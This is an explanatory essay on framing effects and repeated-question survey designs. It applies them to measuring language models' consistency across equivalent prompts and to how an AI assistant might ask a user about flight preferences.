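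A much larger follow-up found some bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, gave six experiments to 13,163 American adults. For each person, two experiments chosen at random measured the outcome once and the other four measured it twice. Measuring twice shrank the effects by 20 percent on average (95 percent confidence interval: 11.5 to 28.5 percent). It also cut the standard error by about half, and by 58 percent in the three experiments where people answered both versions of a question.

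Jordan and colleagues simulated this trade-off for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. With about 400 people, asking twice raised the chance of detecting the effect from 52 to 89 percent, and the estimates were closer to the truth on average despite the bias. With about 1,600 people, asking once was slightly more accurate and detected the effect 98 percent of the time. They recommend asking twice in most applications, or in "many" applications in the published version, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*.

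Their results may be too optimistic for a test of equivalent framings. The three question pairs compared "welfare" with "assistance to the poor," affirmative action for women with affirmative action for racial minorities, and an addiction clinic two miles away with one a quarter of a mile away. People had good reason to answer the two versions differently. When two framings mean the same thing, anyone who notices has a reason to repeat their first answer, so the effect could shrink by much more than 20 percent.

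Repeated asking can also bias effects upward. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports two survey experiments in which measuring the same people repeatedly produced larger effects, apparently because it gave them a chance to revise their views.

### Can a test for carry-over settle the matter?

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show exactly how carry-over biases the combined result. If the gap among first answers is the true effect, then

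combined gap = true effect + ½ (second gap − first gap)

Combining all the answers whenever a test for carry-over finds no difference between the two gaps is risky, because the test is weak. Liu and Zhang reanalyzed data from the 453 people who answered both versions of the welfare question in Clifford and colleagues' study. On a three-point scale, the standard error of the wording effect was 0.070 from first answers alone and 0.033 from both. First answers were enough to reliably detect a wording effect of 0.20 points, but the carry-over test could reliably detect a difference between the gaps only if it was at least 0.34 points. If the real difference were 0.19, this procedure's 95 percent confidence intervals would contain the true effect only 43 percent of the time.

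A large difference between first and second answers is good evidence of carry-over, but finding no difference in a small sample is only weak evidence against it. Liu and Zhang suggest reporting how much carry-over it would take to overturn the conclusion. In the welfare experiment, carry-over that exaggerated the effect would overturn the conclusion only if it made the second gap exceed the first by about 1.5 times the combined effect. That seems unlikely, since the average difference across the eight papers they examined was about a third of the combined effect. This supports the conclusion that the wording matters, but doesn't show that the estimated size of the effect is right.

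### What size of effect to plan for

The council has to guess the size of the effect before it can choose a sample size, and a guess based on published studies will probably be too high. McDonald and colleagues' average effect for moral framing was 0.50 standard deviations before correcting for publication bias and 0.22 after. A yes/no answer near 50 percent has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so these effects would mean gaps of about 25 and 11 points. For 80 percent power, a split ballot needs about 125 people in total to detect the larger effect and 650 to detect the smaller one.

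The studies averaged about 178 participants per effect, enough to detect an effect of 0.50 about 91 percent of the time but an effect of 0.22 only about 31 percent of the time. Many results fell right around the threshold for statistical significance, which McDonald and colleagues suspect reflects selective publication or flexible analysis. The correction is rough because it added 93 hypothetical missing results to make the distribution of results symmetrical.

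Within-person studies gave an average effect size of 0.67, but this doesn't mean that people shift more when they see both versions. Those studies divide the shift by the standard deviation of people's changes, not of their answers. If people's two answers correlated at about 0.72, the same shift would give an effect size of 0.50 when divided by the standard deviation of answers and 0.67 when divided by the standard deviation of changes.

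The smaller figure is safer for planning. With 1,000 residents split between two framings, the council would detect an 11-point gap 94 percent of the time, but with four framings it would detect that gap between a given pair only 69 percent of the time. Effects also varied widely between studies, so 11 points is only a starting guess for the bus lane.

### What extra questions do to respondents

People are less likely to complete long questionnaires. In a 2009 web experiment, Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak told people a survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The longer the stated time, the fewer people started and finished it. Answers near the end were also faster, shorter and more uniform than those near the beginning.

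Repeated asking doesn't always lower the quality of answers much. In a 2018 study, Kirk Bansak and colleagues gave people as many as 30 choices between profiles and found only a limited decline. Answer quality also depends a lot on who is answering. Jordan and colleagues compared two online panels using the same six checks for careless answers, and found that people failed an average of 0.12 checks on one panel and 0.68 on the other.

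Careless answers are a particular problem when a question is repeated because they look like switching. If a tenth of residents are answering at random by the second framing, about 5 percent of all residents will change their answer for that reason alone. The gap among second answers will also shrink by a tenth, which looks like carry-over.

People often don't remember their earlier answers well. In three of Jordan and colleagues' experiments, 30 percent of people gave a different answer the second time, and half of those said their view had stayed about the same. Effects shrank mainly among people who correctly reported whether they had changed, as one would expect if memory causes carry-over. But the experimental treatment affected who reported correctly, so this comparison is only suggestive.

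Putting more questions between the two measurements barely affected the bias. If anything, effects shrank slightly more when the measurements were further apart. Most people finished these surveys in 5 to 10 minutes, so this result is weak evidence about a gap of several weeks.

People may also change how they decide as they answer more questions. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and Wall (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, had 300 people make 32 choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Each amount and delay was hidden in a box that opened when the mouse pointed at it. People opened 8.9 boxes on average for the first choice but only 4.9 for the last. They also increasingly compared the options one feature at a time.

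The framing affected what people compared. Some read the delays in days and others read the same delays in hours. Those who read hours increasingly compared the delays, and they chose the larger, later payment less often. People who answer a question many times in one format can therefore learn to rely on whatever that format makes prominent.

In two further studies, Li and colleagues estimated people's patience after each of 20 questions and checked how well the estimates predicted other behavior. Predictions of choices in a different task were best after seven to nine questions and then became worse. Predictions of everyday behavior such as smoking and flossing leveled off after about six questions, and predictions of credit scores after about seven. For real-world outcomes in these two studies, then, the extra questions were mostly wasted rather than harmful. (Language models have no patience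 to lose, but each repeat still costs computing time.)

### Getting more from fewer questions

The council can save by letting each answer test two features at once. Its framings A, B and C differ in which number comes first and which option comes first. If it replaces D, the agree/disagree version, with one that reverses both orders, half of the sample sees each number order and half sees each option order. Both comparisons then use all 1,000 residents and have a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when the council compares only two groups of 250. The results are simple to interpret only if the effect of one order doesn't depend on the other.

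Another option is to give each resident a random subset of the framings. If everyone gets two of the four, about 167 residents see any given pair, such as A and B. Residents who saw other pairs also help with that comparison, because people who saw A and C, together with people who saw C and B, provide an indirect comparison of A and B. The table assumes that there are 1,000 residents, that there is no carry-over, and that 28 percent of people change their answer between any two framings.

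| Each resident answers | Questions asked | Standard error of the gap between two framings | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two framings | 1,000 | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| One of four | 1,000 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| A random two of four | 2,000 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Both of two | 2,000 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| All four | 4,000 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Giving each person a random subset of the framings is a reasonable compromise. It detects much smaller gaps than giving each person one framing, and nobody has to answer the same question four times.

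Survey researchers compare question formats with a related method called a *multitrait-multimethod* design. Each person answers questions on several topics, each in several formats. For example, residents might give their views on the bus lane, a bike lane and library hours, first by choosing between two sides, then by agreeing or disagreeing, and then on a scale from 0 to 10. If answers about different topics correlate more strongly when they share a format, the format is influencing them. People who agree with everything would produce that pattern on the agree/disagree questions. A statistical model uses the correlations to estimate how much of each answer reflects the person's opinion, the format and random error.

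Asking about three topics in three formats requires nine answers from each person. In 2004, Willem Saris, Albert Satorra and Germà Coenders proposed a split-ballot version in which each random group gets only two of the formats, so each person gives six answers. The model combines the groups to estimate the rest. This version requires large groups and assumes that people's earlier answers don't influence their later ones. It measures how well each format separates people with different opinions, but a format could do that well and still raise everyone's support by 10 points, so the council would need to compare the totals as well.

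Repeating only the questions that matter saves the most. In a 20-question survey, repeating every question adds 20 more, while repeating two adds only two. The bus lane question is worth repeating because the council will vote on the lane and support may be near a majority, but a question about the town newsletter probably isn't.

The repeated question also doesn't need to go to everyone. If a quarter of people change their answer when the framing stays the same, asking 200 residents twice estimates this same-framing baseline with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Asking all 1,000 twice would reduce the error to 1.4 points but would take 800 more questions.

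### Dividing 2,000 questions

Suppose the council has the budget to ask the bus-lane question 2,000 times. It could ask 2,000 residents once each, which would give a standard error of 2.2 points for the effect of the number order but wouldn't show how many people switch. Or it could ask 1,000 residents in both orders, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points but provide no baseline and risk carry-over.

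A mixed design can do some of both. It combines the two number orders with the two option orders to make four framings, and randomly assigns which one each person sees first.

| Group | Residents | Second question, a few weeks later | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 800 | None | 800 |
| New framing | 400 | Number order reversed, option order unchanged | 800 |
| Same framing | 200 | Identical to the first | 400 |
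| Total | 1,400 | | 2,000 |

The 1,400 first answers form an ordinary split ballot, with no carry-over between framings. The standard error is 1.3 points for average support and 2.7 points for the effect of each order, so the council can reliably detect an effect of about 7.5 points or more.

The second answers show how many people switch. If 28 percent of the new-framing group change their answer and 15 percent of the same-framing group do, the noise correction gives

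share who truly switch = (0.28 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.19

The standard error is about 4 points, so the true share is probably between 11 and 26 percent. For these rates, splitting the 600 repeats two to one between the groups makes the error about as small as possible. But at a baseline of 25 percent, the standard error would rise to 7 points, which is larger than the 6 percent estimate. A small pilot survey could show that a question is this noisy before the council spends its whole budget.

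Some people won't come back. If a quarter don't, the council must invite 800 to get 600 second answers. It should also check whether those who return gave different first answers from those who don't.

With only 500 questions, the council should drop the repeats and ask 500 residents once each. It could then reliably detect an effect of about 12.5 points from either order.

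## Running the check on language models

The council had to pay for every answer and worry that a resident's first answer would influence the second. Both problems are smaller with a language model. A researcher can put each framing to the model in a new conversation, where it has no access to its earlier answers as long as any memory feature is off. Repeats are also cheap, and a model can answer the same framing 50 times in a few minutes.

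This lets researchers directly estimate how much a framing moves one respondent, which they have to infer in a survey. If a model supports the bus lane in 40 of 50 runs under framing A and 30 of 50 under framing B, the estimated difference is 20 percentage points. Because each run is a separate conversation, it is also reasonable to treat the answers as independent, an assumption that critics and defenders of true and error theory disputed for people.

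But 50 runs of one model are still answers from one respondent. They give a precise measure of how the model responds to one question and little evidence of how it responds to others. A study of models therefore needs many questions, and its margin of error should depend on the number of questions, not the number of answers.

### Three layers of comparison

For people, the researcher compared a change of framing with a repeat of the same framing. Testing a model takes one more comparison, because models can react to rewordings that nobody would expect to matter. The table uses invented figures for a model that answers the bus-lane question many times.

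| Layer | What the researcher compares | Share of answers that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated | Framing A and framing A again, word for word | 8% |
| Neutral paraphrase | Framing A and a version that says "approve" where A says "adopt" | 12% |
| Changed framing | Framing A and framing B, which begins with the parking spaces kept | 30% |

Any rewording adds 4 points to the noise, so of the 22 points the reframed question adds, 18 are left for the order of the numbers. Without the paraphrase, the researcher would attribute all 22 to the framing. Writing several paraphrases of each framing is better still, because the researcher can then compare the direction of the changes. A framing effect should shift answers the same way in every paraphrase, while general sensitivity to wording should shift them both ways.

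In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the first two layers. Four models answered about 400 factual and mathematical questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to the same question were more likely to differ in correctness if the wordings differed. On one set, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6 percent of comparisons between repeats of the same wording and 17.2 percent of comparisons between wordings. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1 percent of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

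### Why temperature zero can hide noise

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A setting called *temperature* controls how it picks one. At temperature 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely one, which is known as greedy decoding. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and z measures how far the model's internal scores favor "yes", then at temperature T

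P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

As T approaches zero, this probability goes to 100 percent if z is even slightly positive and to zero if z is slightly negative. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to greedy evaluation for this reason, since it reduces a whole distribution of possible answers to a single label. The effect on a framing test can go either way:

| Model's lean | "Yes" under A, temperature 1 | "Yes" under B, temperature 1 | Result at temperature zero |
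|---|---|---|---|
| Almost evenly split | 52% | 48% | "Yes" becomes "no" |
| Strong under A, weak under B | 95% | 55% | No change |

A four-point shift looks like a complete reversal, while a 40-point shift doesn't show up. The same-framing baseline is also close to zero in both rows, so a researcher could mistake an even split for a firm opinion.

Commercial models give varying answers to the same wording even at temperature zero, so the baseline rate of disagreement is above zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, computing 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many people are using the service,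 can change the order of the additions and therefore the answer. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated greedy runs differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, compared with up to 16.4 percent for different wordings.

Temperature zero makes a study easier to reproduce. To learn what users will see, a researcher should run the model at the setting those users use and repeat each prompt enough times to estimate the probability of each answer.

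### How often does a framing change a model's advice?

The most direct test of equivalent framings so far is FrameBench-HPS, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. It has 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each, a user is considering a consequential step, such as putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup, and asks what to do. The gain framing gives the chance that the step will lead to a good outcome, for example 60 percent, and the loss framing gives the chance that it will not, in this case 40 percent. A third version mentions "the estimated probability of a positive outcome". Each scenario appears in all three versions at four levels of probability, which makes 2,880 prompts.

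GPT-5 drafted the scenarios, and the researchers selected and edited them. Two people then checked that each pair described the same decision. Seven models each answered every prompt in a separate query at temperature zero. Each answer had to include a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "uncertain", a risk rating from 1 to 5 and a short explanation.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss framings in 32.4 percent of 6,644 comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63 percent. From the gain framing to the loss framing, it changed from uncertain to no in 1,301 cases and from yes to uncertain in 681, which together make up 92 percent of the changes. When the advice changed, then, the loss framing nearly always made it more cautious. Holleman's account of "forbid" and "allow" is similar, in that the wording mostly determines how people in the middle are counted. A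 user may still care a great deal whether a model is unsure about a treatment or advises against it.

GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, changed its advice most often, in 63 percent of cases. The other six ranged from 22 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33 percent for GPT-5 and averaged 27 percent. The loss framing also raised risk ratings more when success was unlikely, by 0.54 points at a 20 percent chance of success compared with 0.11 points at an 80 percent chance.

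The effect appears in the advice as well as in the labels. Three people read 140 pairs of responses without knowing which framing had produced them. They rated the advice given under the loss framing as presenting more risk (3.51 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale) and as more directive (3.55 versus 3.23).

Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the models on 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style, running each prompt three times. Answers disagreed in 34.3 percent of comparisons between different framings and 7.1 percent of comparisons between repeated runs of the same framing. As with people, the difference between these rates understates the framing effect, so framing must have shifted at least 27 percent of answers on average.

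This follow-up has the first and third layers of the comparison but not the second. Changing the style left the framing effect about as large as before (34 percent of recommendations changed in the conversational versions and 37 percent in the originals), but the follow-up doesn't measure how often the advice changes when only the style changes. Some of the 27 percent could therefore come from near-ties, where any rewording would change the recommendation, especially at temperature zero. The one-sided direction of the changes in the main study is the best reason to think that near-ties don't explain all of them.

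The changes are not necessarily mistakes. As in the information leakage argument, a user who mentions only the chance of failure may be hinting at doubts, and models learn from text written by people who choose their words for such reasons. The scenarios also leave out much of what a careful adviser would want to know, such as how much the user could lose, so the wording may have influenced the answers more than it usually would.

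### Two ways to reduce the effect

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the same 32 scenarios. First, they rewrote the prompt to state both probabilities. Separately, they kept the original framing and added an instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative.

| Version of the prompt | Recommendations that changed between gain and loss |
|---|---|
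| Conversational, no remedy | 34.2% |
| Instruction to ignore the framing | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the rewriting turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, with the chance of success first and the chance of failure second. The model gets identical prompts, so the remaining 6.7 percent is another measurement of noise and had to be close to the 7.1 percent baseline.

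It is still sensible to have a program find the probability in a user's message and add the complementary one. If the program reads the message correctly, this protects the user from getting different advice because of how they phrased the question. But it only removes the framing difference from the input, and the model remains as sensitive to framing as before. A harder test would give the model both probabilities in both orders and check whether its advice stays the same.

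The instruction to disregard framing tests the model itself, and about two-thirds of the changes in its advice remained. This is a reason to be skeptical of any system whose only protection against framing is such an instruction. Zhang and colleagues also warn that more consistent advice isn't necessarily better, and most of their scenarios have no right answer to check it against.

### Questions that suggest an answer

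*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark whose questions have right answers. It turns 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated robot tasks into 54,756 questions. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain and asks which office to name. The correct category is "courts". Some questions name that category ("Is this a courts question?"), and others name a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"). Many also come in a negated form, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" Some add a one-sided reason, such as the person's anger at a store that closed.

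Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the legal, financial and medical questions with greedy decoding. On multiple-choice questions, they scored 55 to 62 percent with a neutral wording, 70 to 90 percent when the question named the right answer, and 48 to 62 percent when it named a wrong one. Models erred more often when the question named a wrong answer than when a neutral question came with a misleading reason. Mistral 7B, for example, was right 28 percent of the time with a wrong answer named and 85 percent with a misleading reason. Larger models were misled less often. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered correctly under every misleading version in 23 percent of cases, while the 70-billion-parameter model did so in 52 percent.

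The main result is that *strict accuracy*, which gives credit for a case only if the model answers every version of it correctly, was much lower than average accuracy. On yes/no questions, average accuracy was 52 to 61 percent, but strict accuracy was zero for every model.

It is easy to read too much into that zero. Each case has about 63 yes/no versions, so a model that was right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get a perfect score on only about half the cases. Each plain question also has a negated twin with the opposite answer, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50 percent, and these models did little better. Several of them clearly leaned toward "yes", and the negated questions are awkward even for people, since "No" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can mean two things. Some of the failures probably come from this lean toward "yes" or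 from misunderstanding the question.

In the more informative multiple-choice results, errors clustered in particular cases. If the largest Llama model's errors had been independent, it would have answered all the misleading versions without error in only 1.5 percent of cases, but it did so in 52 percent. So the model had a robust answer to some cases and not to others, which an overall score for "robustness to framing" would hide. But many of these versions change the question or add a reason, so they test resistance to suggestion more than invariance.

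The robot tasks showed a smaller effect. A simulated robot that took its instructions through GPT-4.1 mini completed 55 percent of the work when the instructions leaned toward the right interpretation and 52 percent when they leaned toward a wrong one.

### Framing and tests of social bias

Framing also affects tests of whether models are fair. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, measure bias separately under positive and negative wordings and subtract one from the other:

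framing disparity = bias under positive framing − bias under negative framing

The researchers applied this check to eight models and three existing sets of questions. One set, BBQ, describes a situation without enough information to tell which of two people did something, so the right answer is "unknown". They counted how often the model fell back on a stereotype instead. On questions about disability, LLaMA-3.2-3b scored −13 under the positive framing, meaning it leaned against the stereotype, and +28 under the negative framing. This 41-point gap is more important than the average of about 7, which looks like a mild bias.

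Which framing produced worse results depended on the test. On BBQ, models showed more bias under negative wordings, but on a set of 520 open-ended prompts, they gave more harmful responses under positive wordings. Lim and colleagues think a stereotype is harder to recognize when it sounds like a compliment. In a third set, about decisions such as who should get something, Gemma-3-12b favored non-binary people over men under one framing and did the reverse under the other.

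Several earlier methods for reducing bias lowered average bias but left much of the gap between framings. In DeFrame, the method Lim and colleagues propose, the model answers, rewrites the question in the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. On BBQ, this cut bias by 93 percent and framing disparity by 92 percent on average. It was less effective on the open-ended prompts. LLaMA-3.1-8b's harmful responses on these prompts fell from 4.7 to 1.7 percent, but the gap between framings fell only from 3.1 to 1.7 points.

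DeFrame takes four model calls per question instead of one. It also loses the independence that makes models convenient to test, because the model sees both framings together. As with people who see two versions side by side, the resulting agreement shows what the model answers after comparing the framings, not what it would have answered to each alone.

### Survey experiments on models, then and now

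Researchers first borrowed these tests from surveys to find out whether models could stand in for human respondents. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, used questions from Pew Research Center's panel to make 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions. Some alterations were known to sway people, such as reversing the order of the options or turning a question into a statement to agree with. Others were typos or scrambled letters, which people read past. Nine models answered each version 50 times at temperature 1.

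No model matched the human pattern on all five kinds of wording change, and typos changed the answers of all nine. Models trained further on human feedback were less sensitive to the survey wording changes than the versions without that training, but usually more sensitive to typos. However, one published example contrasts voting as "a fundamental right" with voting as "a privilege", which would fail any equivalence check.

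For *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from a US census survey. The models tended to pick whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers randomized the order of the options to correct for this, the answers became close to uniformly random. The groups of Americans that some models had seemed to resemble were simply those whose own answers were closest to evenly spread across the options.

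Those models are long out of date, and newer ones do better, though not uniformly. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, at temperature zero. For the three most consistent models, about 90 percent of answers matched the model's most common answer to the same question.

This figure flatters the models. With five yes/no answers, at least 60 percent must match the majority. A model that says "yes" to nearly everything will also look consistent. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore report Cohen's kappa as well, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

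κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model says "yes" to 90 percent of all questions. Two unrelated answers would agree 82 percent of the time by chance, so 88 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33. The actual kappas were between 0.64 and 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner, and 0.31 for LLaMA 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

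The study did not measure how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, and some paraphrases changed the question. One original question is whether higher education should be free to students, and a paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". A model could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second, because free tuition still leaves students with living costs. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from models responding to real differences between the questions.

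Other recent results are less favorable:

- *Prompting from the bench* (2025) put 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of words to 15 models, in nine versions each. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model, at least one version got a different judgment from the rest. If each version had an independent 10 percent chance of an odd answer, about 39 percent of combinations would have been fully consistent. Some versions added a negation, however, so a model that ignored it would look inconsistent every time.
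- *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that turning questions into a yes/no format significantly changed answers across models, tasks and languages.
- *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a political questionnaire in different languages. With paraphrased questions, four of five models shifted in the same direction on economic issues between English and Spanish. With the official wording, only one clearly did.

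A survey study by Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust, but that every model remained sensitive to paraphrases and to the order of the options, according to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026).

### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers grade answers. A scoring program may look for the letter "B" and mark a model wrong for writing out option B in full. If one prompt elicits letters and another elicits sentences, accuracy will seem to depend on the prompt.

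One study gave seven models questions from six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates and graded the answers in two ways. With conventional scoring on one science test, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

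This is a strong objection to many older results. The results in *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) fit it too, since small changes to a prompt had weaker and mostly nonsignificant effects when models could answer freely than when they had to answer in one token. But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as when a new template makes ten answers wrong and ten others right. A split ballot can likewise miss people who switch in opposite directions. When human graders in the study by Hua and colleagues checked 50 questions from each benchmark, the result differed across the 12 templates for 27 percent of the questions overall and 48 percent on the hardest science test.

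The judge may also add variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to judging models and found low consistency between their verdicts, though human readers considered the rewordings highly similar. The templates of Hua and colleagues varied instructions and formatting but did not recast gains as losses. FrameBench-HPS had fixed answer labels, and its human readers noticed a difference in the explanations, so grading errors can't account for its main result.

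### What an average over many prompts leaves out

If one prompt is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to average over many. Faghih and colleagues show what this loses. For each question, let A be the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. The chances that at least one of k random wordings succeeds, and that all of them do, are

at least one success = 1 − (1 − A)^k

all successes = A^k

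A model that answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none averages 50 percent, as does a model that answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Over five randomly chosen wordings, the first model gets all five right for 50 percent of questions, and the second does so for about 3 percent. The first gets at least one right for the same 50 percent of questions, and the second for about 97 percent.

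Real models differ in this way. In about half of 118 model pairs with nearly equal averages, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average on a test of general knowledge, but the older model was 10 points better at getting all five wordings right and 9 points worse at getting at least one right. The newer model is the better choice for someone who can try again after a failure, and the older one for someone who needs it to work every time.

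Averaging opinions across framings has the same weakness. If a model says "yes" in 50 percent of runs, it could be answering at random under every framing, or always saying yes under framing A and no under framing B. With the census questions, randomizing the order removed a bias and left almost no other pattern in the answers. As in the council's survey, the researcher should report each framing separately.

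### Training for consistency

Developers could also train a model to answer equivalent prompts alike. Zhang and colleagues cite a method of this kind from 2026, *Flip-Flop Consistency* by Hejabi and colleagues, which works without labeled answers. In the simplest form of the idea, the developer penalizes the model for the difference between its answers. If it says yes with probability p under framing A and q under framing B, the penalty for that question might be

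(p − q)²

The penalty is zero whenever p equals q. A model that answers yes 80 percent of the time under A and 40 percent under B could therefore end up at 80, 40 or any other percentage under both. It could also learn to answer "uncertain" to everything, which would be consistent but useless. A developer has to add another objective to prevent this, and that objective helps determine which answer the model ends up giving.

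Low disagreement after such training is therefore weak evidence that the training uncovered a view the model already had. The same doubt applies to people who reconcile conflicting answers, but with a model the researcher knows that the training rewarded agreement. Consistent answers can also be wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that several of the models that changed their answers least across paraphrases also had low accuracy.

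Two further checks would make the result more convincing. The researcher can test kinds of framing that weren't used in training, since a model may only have learned to recognize the familiar ones. They can also alter the facts and see whether the answer changes. A model that gives the same advice whether the chance of success is 20 percent or 80 percent has stopped using the number, so its consistency across framings doesn't show robustness.

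### Does a stable answer show that a model has a preference?

In the research on language models, studies that use opinion questions come closest to this check. Much of the other research doesn't bear on it directly, because tests with right answers measure knowledge and FrameBench-HPS measures advice about what someone else should do.

There is a reasonable case for saying that a language model has preferences. Economists infer people's preferences from consistent choices without looking inside their heads. A model that supported free tuition in 98 percent of runs, under every framing, paraphrase and order of options, would meet that standard as well as a person does. In one respect the evidence would be better, because the model can't be repeating an answer it remembers. Simonson's idea of stable, inherent preferences also seems to fit a system whose parameters stay fixed between conversations.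 As with people, some sensitivity to framing needn't count against a preference, as long as the model leans the same way under every framing.

One objection to the check is that stable answers may have simpler explanations than a settled view. A model may favor the first option, tend to say yes, or follow a trained rule about how to handle controversial subjects. Rotating the order of the options and reversing the question can expose the first two, but a trained rule would pass every test of invariance. Answers can also be consistent with one another yet depend on an arbitrary starting point, as in the experiments on coherent arbitrariness. And answering a survey question requires no trade-off from the model, so the answer may not predict what the model does when carrying out a task.

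Much of the disagreement depends on what "preference" means. If it means a disposition to give a certain answer, the three-layer comparison measures it directly, one question at a time, and current models have such dispositions on some questions but not others. If it means something that guides behavior across different situations, a researcher would need to show both that the answer is invariant and that it predicts the model's choices in other tasks, including ones where acting on it means giving something up. Until someone has done that for a given question, "the model answered yes under all 12 wordings" is a safer description than "the model prefers it".

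## When an AI assistant asks a person about their preferences

An AI assistant that books trips or plans meals has to find out what one person wants, usually in two or three questions. It can't give different framings to random groups and compare the totals, as the council could with residents. It can still ask the person the same question in more than one way, though each question takes up the person's time and may influence the next answer.

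Suppose a user named Dana wants an assistant to book a flight. The direct flight costs $400 and takes six hours. The flight with a connection costs $280 and takes nine. The assistant needs to know whether Dana would rather save $120 or three hours.

### Open questions and specific ones

The assistant could ask, "What matters to you in a flight?" This wording barely favors either flight, but Dana will probably answer "not too long and not too expensive", which doesn't help the assistant choose between them. Or it could ask, "Would you pay $120 more to arrive three hours sooner?" A yes or no would be enough to choose a flight, but this wording makes the connecting flight the default and the direct one an extra, which may push Dana toward "no".

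Suppose 1,000 users are choosing between a direct and a connecting flight, and half would be happier on each. If the open question gets a usable answer from 30 percent of them and the assistant guesses for the rest, it will book the wrong flight for about 350 people, 175 in each direction. Suppose the specific question gets an answer from everyone, but its wording leads 250 people to choose the connecting flight regardless of their preference. Half of them, or 125, would have preferred the direct one. That is far fewer mistakes, but they are all in the same direction. A company that earns more from one of the flights could profit from wording that favors it, and no single user would notice anything odd.

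An assistant can reduce a framing's influence by listing what can vary before asking about any particular option. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, had 68 students choose between a cheap backpack and a more comfortable one. The pages showed pictures of either dollar bills or clouds, to make students think of price or comfort. Among students who read only general descriptions of the features, 47 percent chose the cheaper backpack when they saw dollar bills and 11 percent when they saw clouds. Other students first read a list of possible materials, stitching types and padding thicknesses. Only 7 percent of those who then saw dollar bills chose the cheaper one, so the pictures no longer made price more important.

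Carlson and Bond think that people form likes and dislikes as they read such a list, before the context can influence them. The groups had only about 17 students each, but two further studies gave similar results with other kinds of context, one of them framing. The assistant could start by telling Dana that flights differ in price, length, number of stops and time of arrival. The list itself may influence Dana, who is less likely to think of anything it leaves out.

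### Asking from both sides

The assistant can also ask a second specific question that reverses the tradeoff: "Would you spend three more hours traveling to save $120?" Both questions describe the same two flights. If Dana would pay for the direct flight in the first and refuses the connection in the second, the wording probably didn't decide either answer. If Dana says no to both, the two answers favor different flights, and the assistant can't yet tell which one Dana prefers.

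In a field experiment with 1,292 gym members, researchers offered commitment contracts, which help people stick to a plan by restricting their later choices or penalizing them for failing. *How are preferences for commitment revealed?* (2019) reports that many members accepted both a contract to go to the gym more and a contract to go less. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, put the overlap at about half of those who agreed to go more. Economists often treat demand for such contracts as a sign that people know they lack self-control. Offering only the contract to go more would have hidden the overlap, and these members would have appeared to want help exercising.

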